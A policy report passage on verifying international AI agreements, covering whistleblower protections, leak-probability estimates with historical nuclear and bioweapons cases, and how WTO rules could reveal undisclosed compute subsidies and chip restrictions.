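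Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The protection against retaliation applies from 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Whistleblowers are protected even if they turn out to be wrong, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported. An employer that dismisses a whistleblower has to prove that the report wasn't the reason.

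In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, opened its own reporting channel, the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It accepts anonymous reports and documents from people with a professional connection to a model's provider. Officials can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning who the person is. The AI Office should tell the whistleblower what it is doing about the report within three months, or six in exceptional cases, but a large training run could finish in that time.

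The Commission's description doesn't restrict the tool to people in the EU, so an engineer in California could apparently use it to report that an American company had failed to notify the Commission of a large model. The tool is one of the few existing ways for an insider to report to a foreign authority, but EU law would give the engineer little protection against an employer in California.

SB 53 covers fewer people. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may exclude the people who run the cluster and certainly excludes electricians. Those employees may report breaches of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An undeclared training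 run might be neither a breach nor such a danger. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect people who report any AI-related violation of federal law or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that this would include reports of dangers that aren't yet illegal, whereas most existing laws protect only reports of legal violations. They also consider the test broader than California's, which requires a catastrophic risk. Under the Senate bill, someone who lost their job for reporting could get it back, with double the lost pay and compensation for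 legal costs.

The bill would also stop companies from using contracts to remove these rights. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Banning such contracts would reduce the financial risk of speaking out, although employees might still fear for their careers.

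Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026. It was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley and Senator Chris Coons have also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress was still negotiating that bill in mid-November, and it isn't clear whether the final text will include the amendment.

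California's protections could also disappear. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that a draft federal package would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. The draft includes some whistleblower protections.

China doesn't appear to have a law for AI whistleblowers. Its cybersecurity law lets anyone report threats to network security and requires the authorities to keep the person's details confidential. Its generative AI measures let users report services that break the rules. Chinese market regulators also pay up to 1 million yuan, about $140,000, for tips about serious violations in areas such as food and medicines. The government therefore has experience rewarding insiders, but only for reporting to Chinese officials.

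### The same report to a foreign inspector

These laws can help a government find out what a company is hiding from it. But if the government itself ordered the undeclared run, the whistleblower would be reporting to the people hiding it. The US bill allows reports to any member of Congress, who might belong to the opposition, but it doesn't name any foreign or international body as a recipient.

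The bill also protects only a "lawful act", and telling an international inspectorate about a secret run at a defence laboratory could be a serious crime. The US Espionage Act allows life imprisonment, and in some cases the death penalty, for giving defence information to a foreign government. At a private company, information about a run might instead be a trade secret. US law gives immunity to people who confidentially disclose trade secrets to American officials or a lawyer to report a crime, but this immunity does not cover disclosure to foreign inspectors.

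In China, illegally giving state secrets or intelligence to an organisation abroad normally carries five to ten years in prison, with life imprisonment or death possible in the gravest cases. In 2023 China broadened its counter-espionage law to cover other documents and data that bear on national security, and a record of how a state laboratory uses its chips could easily qualify. The EU's whistleblower directive leaves national rules on classified information in place, and the AI Act doesn't apply to purely military systems, so a European who exposed a secret military training run might have no protection either.

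Even a report to one's own authorities might not be protected. The US bill covers violations of federal law, so failing to declare a training run under a treaty would count only if the duty to declare it were also enforceable as federal law. Otherwise the whistleblower would have to argue that the run posed a substantial and specific danger.

### Protection under a treaty

The parties could promise not to punish anyone who reports a violation to the treaty's inspectors. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the Manhattan Project and later campaigned for disarmament, proposed that a nuclear treaty should make such reporting a right and a duty. The Aarhus Convention, a European treaty on access to environmental information, already forbids its parties to penalise or harass people for using their rights under it. In 2021 its parties agreed to appoint a special rapporteur who can intervene quickly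 when someone is in danger.

A state willing to hide a training run might also break its promise to protect whistleblowers, or prosecute them on a pretext such as tax evasion. The promise would be more useful for honest governments, whose secrecy laws might otherwise forbid employees to talk to inspectors. It would also make arresting a known source itself a violation, which other states could detect without finding any chips.

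States would be more likely to agree if the promise were narrow. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that the parties decide in advance what a whistleblower may disclose. Employees could describe a violation and tell inspectors where to look, but couldn't hand over a model, its data or its code. The parties would also agree on limits to inspectors' questions, so employees could tell their government if an inspector was trying to learn trade secrets.

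Employees need a safe way to speak, and an encrypted message doesn't help someone whose computer or office is under surveillance. The paper therefore suggests that relevant employees regularly visit an office secured by the inspectors. They would all go, and for the same length of time, so a visit wouldn't identify the whistleblower. At half an hour per person, seeing 2,000 employees once a year would take 1,000 hours, or about seven months of work for one interviewer. This would be much harder at TSMC or Amazon's cloud business, which each have around 100,000 employees.

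During the visit, employees could use a computer supervised by both sides, with the screen hidden from both, to read the parts of the declaration that concern their own work. An employee who did not know that the company was cheating might notice that the declaration lists 2,000 chips for a project that used 5,000. The government could leave employees it did not want questioned off the interview list, but inspectors could check the list against published papers and social media, and colleagues might mention who was missing.

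The UN inspections in Iraq show how hard private interviews are to obtain. In November 2002 the Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview anyone without Iraqi officials present, and to take the person and their family abroad. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, reported on 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, that they had asked 38 people for private interviews and ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms. He considered the interviews useful but thought it difficult to rule out pressure on people inside Iraq.

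Asylum would protect people who could leave, but a government can stop staff in its most sensitive jobs from going abroad, or threaten their relatives. Rewards might persuade other people to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects with their help, and paid about $600 million in 2023. A treaty violation wouldn't necessarily produce a fine to share, so the parties would need to set up a fund for rewards.

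### How likely is a leak?

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much the number of people matters. Let N be the number who know about a violation and q the chance that any one of them reveals it in a given year. If they decide independently,

probability of at least one leak in a year = 1 - (1 - q)^N

| People who know | q = 1 in 1,000 | q = 1 in 10,000 | q = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
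| 200 | 18% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 2,000 | 86% | 18% | 2% |

If 2,000 people know, a leak is very likely at the highest rate and very unlikely at the lowest. Nobody knows which rate is right. The true rate would depend on the pay, fear, loyalty and beliefs of the people involved, and on whether they had someone they could safely tell.

The number of people is easier to estimate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counted the contributors named in the papers describing three models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If q is 1 in 1,000, the yearly chance of a leak would be 25%, 41% and 71%. These lists probably omit many data centre workers and suppliers. But someone hiding a run would choose a smaller team and tell some of its members very little.

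If AI systems did most of the engineering, a violator's team could shrink further, perhaps to a few leaders and the people who maintain the data centre. The same paper considers requiring that these systems be trained to refuse prohibited work and report it. A violator could remove that training, but whoever removed it would then know about the violation.

People also don't decide independently whether to leak. Suppose a foreign government thinks that q is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and that 2,000 people know. All 2,000 live under the same police and have the same employer, so the same rate applies to all of them. The chance of a leak is 86% at the higher rate and 2% at the lower one, so the correct estimate is the average of the two, 44%. Putting the average rate into the formula instead gives 64%, which is too high.

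Finally, the leak has to reach someone who believes it. If a third of reports get that far, the 86% falls to 49%.

### Vanunu, Pasechnik and Natanz

Israel built a reactor near Dimona in the late 1950s and early 1960s. An underground plant next to it extracted plutonium for weapons. American scientists visited Dimona repeatedly in the 1960s without finding the plant, reportedly because their hosts had bricked up the lifts. The plant stayed hidden for about 20 years, until Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who had lost his job there, gave *The Sunday Times* a detailed account and about 60 photographs.

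The newspaper had nuclear scientists question him and examine the photographs before it published the story in October 1986. The scientists included Theodore Taylor, who had designed American bombs. The newspaper used Vanunu's production figures to estimate that Israel had 100 to 200 warheads, far more than most outsiders had thought. Many later estimates are around 90, so the evidence for the plant was stronger than the evidence for the number of weapons. Israel has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

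Being in Europe didn't protect Vanunu. Israeli agents lured him from London to Rome, drugged him and took him to Israel by ship before the article appeared. He spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. He hadn't even exposed a treaty violation, because Israel hadn't joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, by continuing its weapons programme under Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make civilian medicines and vaccines. Western governments became more suspicious after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, though the Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. The violation had lasted 14 years when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a business trip to Paris in 1989.

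Pasechnik described a much larger programme than Western analysts had imagined, including work on antibiotic-resistant plague. British and American officials questioned him, confronted Moscow in 1990 and obtained visits to four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Soviet hosts obstructed the visitors, who still saw equipment that was hard to explain as civilian. Pasechnik was a senior insider, but confirming his report took about three years. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme, and Biopreparat's former deputy head, Ken Alibek, defected and supported much of Pasechnik's account.

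In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear facility at Natanz, where construction had been going on for perhaps two years. The group called it a fuel production plant. Analysts at a Washington research institute studied satellite images and in December identified it as a uranium enrichment plant, which can produce either reactor fuel or material for bombs. IAEA inspectors saw centrifuges there in February 2003 and later found traces of highly enriched uranium. By November the IAEA had concluded that Iran had been hiding its enrichment work for 18 years.

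The group credited sources inside Iran, but many researchers suspect that a foreign intelligence service supplied the information. If so, Natanz is weak evidence that insiders expose secret programmes on their own initiative. The rules that applied to Iran at the time also didn't require it to declare a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The tip was valuable because it led inspectors to the violations they established, which were undeclared uranium imports and experiments elsewhere.

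The first two cases allow a very crude estimate of q. Vanunu said that about 150 people had access to the underground plant. Over 20 years, that is 3,000 person-years for one public leak, or a yearly chance of 1 in 3,000 per person. Biopreparat had about 30,000 employees at its peak, which gives up to 450,000 person-years over the 15 years before Pasechnik defected, although many employees didn't know about the weapons work. With 2,000 people, the chance of a leak in a year is 49% at the first rate and 0.4% at the second. Even these figures may be too high, because the calculation can't include programmes that nobody ever exposed.

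Long delays before a leak would be a bigger problem for AI than for nuclear weapons. A training run may last three months. If 2,000 people know about it and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of leaking, the chance of a leak during the run is 39%. A later leak could still prove the violation, but by then the model would exist and its owner could have copied it.

### False and malicious reports

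Some reports will be wrong, and a few will be lies. Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi who had sought asylum in Germany, told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The US government used his story to make its case for war at the UN Security Council in February 2003, even though the Germans had largely kept American officials from questioning him. Nobody found the laboratories, and in 2011 he admitted he had made them up.

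A source that has been right before can still be wrong. In 2015, the group that had revealed Iran's secret enrichment site at Natanz claimed to have found another near Tehran. Its evidence included a photograph of a heavy door, which outside analysts traced to the website of an Iranian company that sold safes.

A rival government has a reason to invent reports under an AI agreement. It could send an anonymous tip about a military data centre in the hope that inspectors would bring back useful intelligence. Screening should therefore start with whether the source could have known what they claim. Inspectors can ask the source about things the inspectors already know, such as the layout of a building or the name of a supervisor, and about things they can check later. They also need to trace each report to its origin, because several agencies may be repeating one person's story.

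Rewards make false reports more tempting, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests paying only when other evidence confirms the allegation. Penalties for deliberate lies would also help, and the EU directive requires them. They shouldn't apply to honest mistakes, because a security guard who had seen only one room of a suspicious building would then risk punishment for reporting it.

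Checking a true report can expose the person who made it. If inspectors go straight to one rack out of hundreds, the operator will look for the few people who could have told them about it. Inspectors could wait for the next routine visit and examine that rack along with 30 others, but this would give the hidden training run more time to finish.

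## Revealing undisclosed compute subsidies

When a government pays for computing power, there is usually a record in a budget, a tax return or a company's accounts. Outsiders can sometimes find these records without an informant or access to the data centre. But the parties first have to agree on what counts as a subsidy, or a government could leave a payment out of its declaration by calling it something else. The 166 members of the WTO already accept a definition in trade law.

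### The WTO's definition

The WTO's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* defines a subsidy as a financial contribution by a government or public body that confers a benefit. The contribution can be money, tax the government chooses not to collect, or goods and services it supplies. The contribution still counts if the government tells a private company to make it. It confers a benefit if the recipient gets better terms than the market would offer, so a government loan at the ordinary commercial rate isn't a subsidy.

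Most of the rules apply only to specific subsidies, meaning those that a government limits to certain companies or industries, or to companies in a designated region. A low tax rate for every business isn't specific. But a programme with neutral rules can be specific in practice if a few companies receive most of the money.

| Support for compute | Government's contribution | Is there a benefit? | Is it specific? |
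|---|---|---|---|
| Vouchers for renting chips | Grant | Yes, the user's bill falls | Depends on who can apply |
| Free time on a public supercomputer | Service | Yes, if similar chips cost money elsewhere | Yes, if officials reserve it for chosen companies |
| Cheap electricity | Electricity, or part of the bill | Yes, if the price is below the market's | Yes, if only data centres get it |
| Tax relief on servers | Uncollected tax | Yes, if other businesses pay the tax | Yes, if only data centres get it |
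| Government loan | Loan | Yes, if a commercial loan would cost more | Yes, if it is only for AI companies |
| State purchase of shares | Equity | Yes, if private investors would have refused the terms | Yes, if the state picks the companies |

Chinese local governments openly advertise several kinds of compute subsidy. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, budgets 128 million yuan a year for computing and AI, including 50 million (about $7 million) for compute vouchers, according to Lian (2026). South China Morning Post's *Chinese cities offer subsidies to boost access to the computing power* describes similar vouchers for companies and researchers in other cities. The city of Jiujiang offers computing subsidies and rewards for electricity use. It also has a state fund of 2 billion yuan that had paid out 1.085 billion by June 2026, mainly for power and computing infrastructure, according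 to Zhang and Xu (2026).

Some of this support depends on location. The Inner Mongolia Government's *关于支持内蒙古和林格尔集群绿色算力产业发展的若干意见* (2024) withholds support from large new data centres outside the designated Horinger cluster. The Gansu Provincial Government's *关于支持全国一体化算力网络国家枢纽节点(甘肃)建设运营的若干措施* (2022) tells cities and counties not to offer land or tax advantages, in principle, to new data centres outside the Qingyang cluster. Limits like these make a subsidy specific under the WTO's rules.

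### Hard cases

Suppose a government builds a cluster of 10,000 H100s that any researcher in the country can use for free. Users benefit, but if the rules for getting time are objective and automatic, the support isn't specific, so the government doesn't have to notify it. The government might also argue that the cluster is general infrastructure, like a road, which the definition of a subsidy excludes. Both arguments weaken if a committee chooses among applicants, or if three AI companies end up with most of the hours. Still, a government might legitimately never notify a cluster that could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in a month.

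Compute is also usually a service, while the Agreement covers trade in goods. The WTO's agreement on services only commits members to negotiate about subsidies. A government could therefore claim it doesn't have to report its support for a company that rents out chips. The EU has tried to close this gap in its own trade deals. Clauses from EU drafts in Law Insider's *Definition and Scope* use the WTO's definition of a subsidy but apply it to suppliers of both goods and services. An AI agreement would need similar wording to cover subsidies for compute providers.

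State ownership makes it even harder to measure state support. The Insider's *Китай потратит $295 млрд на сеть дата-центров, чтобы вытеснить Nvidia* cites a Bloomberg report that China may spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of data centres. The state companies China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of them. The money would come mainly from government debt, and at least 80% of the technology from Chinese suppliers. Bloomberg's sources said the plan was at an early stage. Despite its size, the project could involve little subsidy if the operators paid commercial interest and charged market rents, but renting out the chips at a loss would subsidise every customer.

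Governments can also help companies without paying them. Rhodium Group's *Far From Normal* (2025) describes how China enforces regulations selectively in favour of certain companies and steers others through state ownership, Communist Party cells and small shareholdings with special rights. These practices can have effects similar to those of a subsidy, but even an honest and complete WTO notification might omit them.

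### The duty to notify

Article 25 of the Agreement requires members to notify their specific subsidies by 30 June each year, although in practice they now submit full notifications every two years. For each subsidy, they must state its form, amount, purpose and duration, and provide enough statistics for others to judge its effect on trade. Notifying a subsidy isn't an admission that it breaks the rules. Members with nothing to notify must confirm that in writing, so the WTO can tell a government that claims to have no subsidies from one that hasn't replied.

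Any member can ask another in writing about a subsidy, or ask why a measure wasn't notified. The Agreement requires an answer "as quickly as possible" but sets no deadline. IISD's *As WTO Talks Continue on Subsidy Reform Initiatives, Concerns Persist* describes an American proposal to allow 60 days for the first answer and 30 for follow-up questions.

If a member thinks another has left out a subsidy, it can raise the matter with that government. If the government still doesn't notify the measure promptly, the member can report it to the WTO's subsidies committee in what is called a counter-notification. In October 2011 the United States counter-notified nearly 200 Chinese programmes. China had notified its subsidies only once since joining the WTO in 2001, and it submitted its second notification that month. Its first notification of provincial and local subsidies followed in 2016. Counter-notification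 can therefore push a government to disclose more, but someone has to discover the programme first.

Many WTO members report their subsidies late or not at all. By 30 October 2026, 73 members had submitted the notification due in June 2025 and 93 hadn't, according to the WTO's *Transparency remains core priority in work of subsidies committee* (2026). The submission rate, including members that reported no subsidies, has fallen from 77% for 1995 to 44% for 2025. *WTO Disappointed in Members Ignoring Requests to Report Their Subsidies* (Williams, 2016) reported that 89 members hadn't submitted notifications at the same stage of the 2015 round, and that 63 still hadn't submitted those due in 2013.

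A missing notification is weak evidence of concealment, because many governments lack the staff to prepare one. The WTO offers help, but only nine of the 33 members it invited to its November 2026 training had said they would attend. The Agreement also imposes no fine for failing to notify. China submitted a notification for 2025, but it is unclear whether it is complete, and the committee was still reviewing it in October. Other members could start by checking whether it includes the provincial electricity discounts described below.

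The European Union demands more from its own members. They normally have to notify the European Commission of planned state aid and wait for approval before paying it, although many routine types of aid are exempt. They also have to publish individual awards above €100,000, generally in a public database that names the recipient, the authority that paid and the form of support, so a foreign analyst can look up a data centre company by name. If a government skips a required approval, the Commission can order the company to repay the aid with interest, which gives the company a reason to check that its government followed the rules. Recipients have no comparable incentive under WTO rules.

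The EU records have gaps too. They leave out small awards, and the amount of tax relief may appear only as a range. Free computing time for start-ups on the EU's jointly funded supercomputers may also be missing, because money that EU institutions control directly doesn't count as state aid.

### Estimating what a government left out

Analysts usually begin with budgets, procurement notices and company accounts. Suppose a province budgets 200 million yuan for computing subsidies, while data centre companies there report receiving 350 million from governments. The other 150 million may have come from the central government, an earlier year's budget or an undeclared programme. If a city-owned company invites bids for 5,000 AI chips, the procurement notice may give the delivery date and address.

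Support given through loans and shares takes more calculation to value. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compares the interest a company pays with what a similar borrower would pay on commercial terms. If a company borrows $1 billion at 2%, the support is worth $30 million a year if the commercial rate is 5%, or $20 million if it is 4%. For state-owned shares, the OECD compares the company's returns with those that private investors would require. In a 2019 study, it estimated that 21 large semiconductor companies received more than $50 billion in total government support from 2014 to 2018.

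Global Trade Alert, an independent monitoring project based in Switzerland, collects announcements of individual measures, mostly from official sources, and judges whether each one discriminates against foreign businesses. Its records can reveal subsidies that a government has published at home but not notified to the WTO. They are less useful for comparing countries, because a government that publishes everything will appear to intervene more than one that publishes little.

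All these methods are difficult to apply to China. Local governments there provide many of the grants and tax incentives, and Rhodium Group finds the country unwilling to share details about them. Rhodium considers inputs sold below market price the hardest form of support to examine, because data are lacking. Cheap electricity for data centres is one of these inputs.

### Half-price electricity for Chinese chips

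In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that some Chinese local governments were cutting large data centres' electricity bills by up to half if they used Chinese chips. Il Sole 24 Ore's *China subsidies reduce bills for those not using AI Nvidia chips* names the provinces of Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia. Technology companies had complained to regulators about the cost of running chips from Huawei and Cambricon, most of which use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips*, the discount cut the price to about 0.4 yuan, or 5.6 US cents, per kilowatt-hour. Some data centres could also get enough cash to cover about a year's operation.

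Many outlets carried the story, including Reuters in *China offers tech giants cheap power to boost domestic AI chips* and Trivium China in *How China’s AI infrastructure push supports its drive for tech self-sufficiency*. These accounts all repeat the Financial Times, which relied on unnamed sources, so together they are no stronger evidence than a single report. *Domestic substitution in AI chips*, from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, also describes energy subsidies meant to move data centres to domestic chips.

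Official documents support parts of the story. Inner Mongolia's 2024 policy promises data centres low-cost electricity. The condition about Chinese chips has less direct support, though the Yuzhong District Government in Chongqing has published a similar, small-scale policy. Its *渝中区促进算力经济高质量发展若干政策（试行）* (2025) offers up to 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) for some computing projects that use domestic technology.

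If the report is right, the discount easily meets the WTO's definition of a specific subsidy. A government supplies electricity or pays part of the bill, the data centre pays less than the market price, and only some companies qualify. The condition about chips matters even more, because the WTO prohibits subsidies that depend on using domestic instead of imported goods. It automatically treats these subsidies as specific, and a complaining country doesn't have to prove harm to its industry. China might argue that data centres provide services, which looks like a weak defence because the condition directly affects trade in chips.

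A complaint must include the available evidence that the subsidy exists. A local notice that sets out the condition, or a company's approved application, would be much better evidence than a newspaper article with anonymous sources. If talks don't settle the matter within 30 days, the complaining government can ask for a panel to judge it.

The discount may save the companies less than it seems. Tom's Hardware reports that switching to Chinese chips raised data centres' electricity use by 30% to 50%. If a data centre uses 40% more electricity at half the price, its bill falls by only 30%. But the WTO's test compares the price paid for electricity with the market price, so the higher consumption doesn't cancel the benefit.

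### How much is the discount worth?

Analysts can estimate the value of cheap electricity with the price-gap method:

yearly subsidy = electricity used in a year x (fair price - price paid)

A 100 MW site that runs at full power all year uses 100,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours, or 876 million kWh. If it pays 3 cents per kWh less than the fair price, the subsidy is about $26 million a year. At an average of 70% of full power, the subsidy would be about $18 million.

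Satellite images and permits can give a rough estimate of the site's power. The fair price of its electricity is more open to dispute. Caixin Global's *Expert Calls for Electricity Computing Integration to Build China's AI Edge* (2026) gives a range of 0.3 to 0.7 yuan per kWh for China. Fudzilla's *China provides cheap juice for AI datacentres* (2025) gives an American industrial average of 9.1 cents per kWh. The table assumes that the site pays the reported 5.6 cents and runs at full power.

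| Benchmark for the fair price | Cents per kWh | Yearly subsidy for 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of Caixin Global's range | 4.2 | None |
| 3 cents above the price paid | 8.6 | $26 million |
| American industrial average | 9.1 | $31 million |
| Top of Caixin Global's range | 9.8 | $37 million |
| Twice the price paid | 11.2 | $49 million |

The last row assumes a discount of exactly 50%, which implies an original price of 0.8 yuan, above Caixin Global's range. The typical discount may be smaller than half, or the two sources may include different taxes and grid charges.

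The WTO's guidelines base the benchmark for government-supplied goods on market conditions in the country where the buyer receives them. An American price is therefore a poor starting point, though WTO judges have accepted outside benchmarks where a government dominates its home market. Prices on the Chinese coast are also a poor guide because, according to Tom's Hardware, electricity in the inland provinces is about 30% cheaper even before the discount. A data centre that moves inland for that reason hasn't necessarily received a subsidy. The best comparison would be with a nearby factory that uses a similar amount of electricity around the clock and gets no special support.

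### The same test in Virginia

The American state of Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, exempts large ones from sales tax on servers and other equipment. A company generally qualifies by investing $150 million and creating 50 well-paid jobs. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated that the exemption was worth about $930 million in the 2023 financial year.

This also looks like a specific subsidy. The state gives up tax it would otherwise collect, and although the criteria are public and objective, only data centres can use the exemption. It is worth as much as a 3-cent electricity discount for about 35 sites of 100 MW. However, companies in Virginia can use chips from any country, so the WTO's ban on favouring domestic goods doesn't apply. Another member would have to show that the exemption had harmed its interests, and would face the same argument about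 goods and services.

Virginia's measure is also much easier to find, because the law and its estimated cost are public. France would be harder to compare. It helped the AI company Mistral build data centres, according to Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025), but nobody can calculate how much of that help was a subsidy without knowing its terms.

### From a subsidy to a training run

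Inspectors can use subsidy records to decide where to look for undeclared compute. Suppose a province spends $26 million a year on a discount of 3 cents per kWh, enough to cover an average load of 100 MW. If its declared eligible data centres use only 60 MW, the other 40 MW is unaccounted for. At the Horinger site's 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, 40 MW could power 19,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 15 days. The gap could also come from a late payment or an accounting error, but it would give inspectors a reason to ask for the list of recipients.

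Subsidy applications may be more useful than subsidy totals. Officials who offer a discount only to data centres that use Chinese chips presumably have to check which chips each one uses, so their files may contain addresses, power needs and equipment lists. Semafor also cites a Reuters report that China has banned foreign AI chips from new data centres that received any state money. To enforce the ban, officials would need to know which projects received state money. Other states could ask to compare these files with the chip registry.

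Subsidy records can't show what subsidised chips are computing. Hohhot's 50 million yuan in vouchers would buy about 3.5 million H100-hours at $2 an hour, or roughly 5 x 10^24 FLOP. That is five times the limit Scher and colleagues propose for a training run, but the vouchers might pay for hundreds of small projects and no large run. Some subsidised chips may be little used, since Caixin Global puts the utilisation of GPUs in China below 30%.

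A hidden training run may receive no recognisable subsidy. A profitable company can fund its own run, and a defence ministry can pay for one from a secret budget. WTO rules let members withhold information if they consider that disclosing it would harm their essential security interests. Subsidy notifications are due every two years, which is too infrequent to catch most runs in progress.

No AI agreement in force appears to require states to declare compute subsidies, and the main proposals don't appear to either. Plan A and the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues both concentrate on chips, data centres and the work done there. Negotiators who want such a duty could start from the list in Article 25 and add the recipient's name, the site, and the megawatts and H100-equivalents that the money supports. They would also need to cover services and public clusters open to everyone, and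 to require governments to disclose any condition on whose chips the recipient may use.

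## Revealing undisclosed chip restrictions

Undisclosed chip restrictions can be harder to detect than subsidies, which usually show up in somebody's accounts. An official's phone call telling a company not to order foreign chips may leave no record, and the company may not dare to talk about it. Other governments want to know about such restrictions because they affect trade and how much compute a country will have. If a country's companies suddenly stop ordering foreign chips, its partners need to know whether the companies are building fewer data centres or have found another supply.

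### From published rules to limits inside the chip

| Restriction | Example | Who knows about it at first |
|---|---|---|
| Published export control | The US rule on rented chips, in effect since November 2026 | Everyone |
| Unpublished instruction to a firm | The US licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip, April 2025 | The firm and the officials |
| Informal order not to buy | Chinese officials' reported instructions on Nvidia's H200, January 2026 | The companies and customs officers concerned |
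| Delay in licensing | Japanese export licences for chips in the 1980s, which took up to three months | Each applicant |
| Technical limit in the chip | Nvidia graphics cards from 2021 that slowed down when mining cryptocurrency | The designer, unless it announces the limit or a buyer measures it |

Governments can disagree even about a published control. In June 2026 China criticised new US guidance on AI chips, but lawyers considered it more a clarification than a new restriction (Liu, 2026, *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*).

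The other four can fall outside a rule that requires publication. Such rules normally cover measures "of general application", which arguably excludes a letter to one company. In a 1998 case about poultry, the WTO's appeal judges held that a licence issued to a specific company is not a measure of general application. An informal order may have no text to publish, and the government can call it advice. With a licensing delay, the licence requirement is public, but the delay itself isn't a rule. An applicant who has waited three months can't tell whether officials are blocking the sale or are just busy.

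A chipmaker may build a technical limit into a product for its own reasons. Buyers can find a simple limit by comparing a chip's speed with that of the same model sold elsewhere. A limit that applies only to certain workloads, as with the graphics cards, is harder to find because the test has to include one of those workloads.

### What trade law requires

Article X of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), part of the WTO's rules, requires governments to promptly publish trade rules of general application and agreements between governments that affect trade policy. They may withhold confidential information if disclosing it would impede law enforcement, harm the public interest or damage a company's legitimate commercial interests. The WTO's *Article X Publication and Administration of Trade Regulations* shows that the ban on enforcing a new restriction before publishing it covers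 only imports. A government can therefore start enforcing an export control and publish it shortly afterwards.

Article XI bans most restrictions on imports and exports other than duties, taxes and charges, whether or not the government publishes them. The leading case on informal restrictions is about chips. In 1986 Japan promised the United States that it would stop its chipmakers from selling below cost, including in other countries. Japan's trade ministry, MITI, asked companies not to make such sales but didn't forbid them. It also monitored the companies' costs and prices and issued forecasts of supply and demand to influence production. The European Economic Community complained, and Japan replied that its requests weren't binding.

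In 1988 a panel of trade judges rejected that defence. The WTO's *Article XI General Elimination of Quantitative Restrictions* sets out the panel's two tests for when a request counts as a restriction:

1. There are reasonable grounds to believe that companies had sufficient incentives to comply, or sufficient disincentives not to.
2. The restriction essentially depended on government action.

Japan's system met both criteria. According to the GATT report, Japan itself told the panel that the system would collapse if chipmakers pursued their own profits and ignored MITI. The panel also ruled that export licence delays of up to three months violated Article XI. An earlier panel had accepted a licence issued on the fifth working day as automatic.

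An informal order or a licensing delay can therefore be illegal under Article XI. But the panel declined to decide whether Japan should have published its measures, because Japan had to remove them or make them comply with the rules anyway. In March 1989, two and a half years after the deal with the US, Japan announced that it would collect export prices only after the chips had been exported (Raghavan, 1989, *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring*).

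A 2012 decision also requires WTO members to notify one another of their restrictions. They must submit a full list every two years and should report changes within six months. The WTO's *How to notify Quantitative Restrictions (QR)* lists ten kinds of measure, including bans, quotas, non-automatic licensing and "voluntary" export restraints. Members must give a legal justification for each measure. The list of measures is only indicative, but it doesn't include informal orders not to buy. Technical regulations are excluded because another WTO agreement covers them.

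If a government doesn't notify a restriction, the country it affects can file a "reverse notification", according to CAREC's *WTO Notification Requirements Background and Procedures*. It can also raise the matter in the WTO's market access committee. Members discussed 33 trade concerns there in March 2026, seven of them new, according to Bahamas Trade Info's *Market Access Committee adopts decision on recording the resolution of trade concerns* (2026). As with subsidies, both options require somebody to discover the restriction first.

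### The security exception and China's complaint

Article XXI, reproduced by the Jean Monnet Program (2025), lets governments depart from these rules for security reasons. Paragraph (a) lets a government withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests. Paragraph (b) lets it take action it considers necessary to protect those interests in certain circumstances, including trade that supplies a military establishment and an "emergency in international relations".

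The US has long argued that each government can decide for itself whether paragraph (b) applies. Every WTO panel that has considered the question has disagreed, according to Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*. The first ruling came in April 2019, in a dispute over Russian limits on Ukrainian goods in transit. *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* explains that the panel found an emergency had existed since 2014 and ruled for Russia. The panel also checked whether the measures could plausibly protect Russia's security, according to tralac. In December 2022, panels rejected the same defence for American restrictions on steel and aluminium because they found no such emergency, according to the Third World Network.

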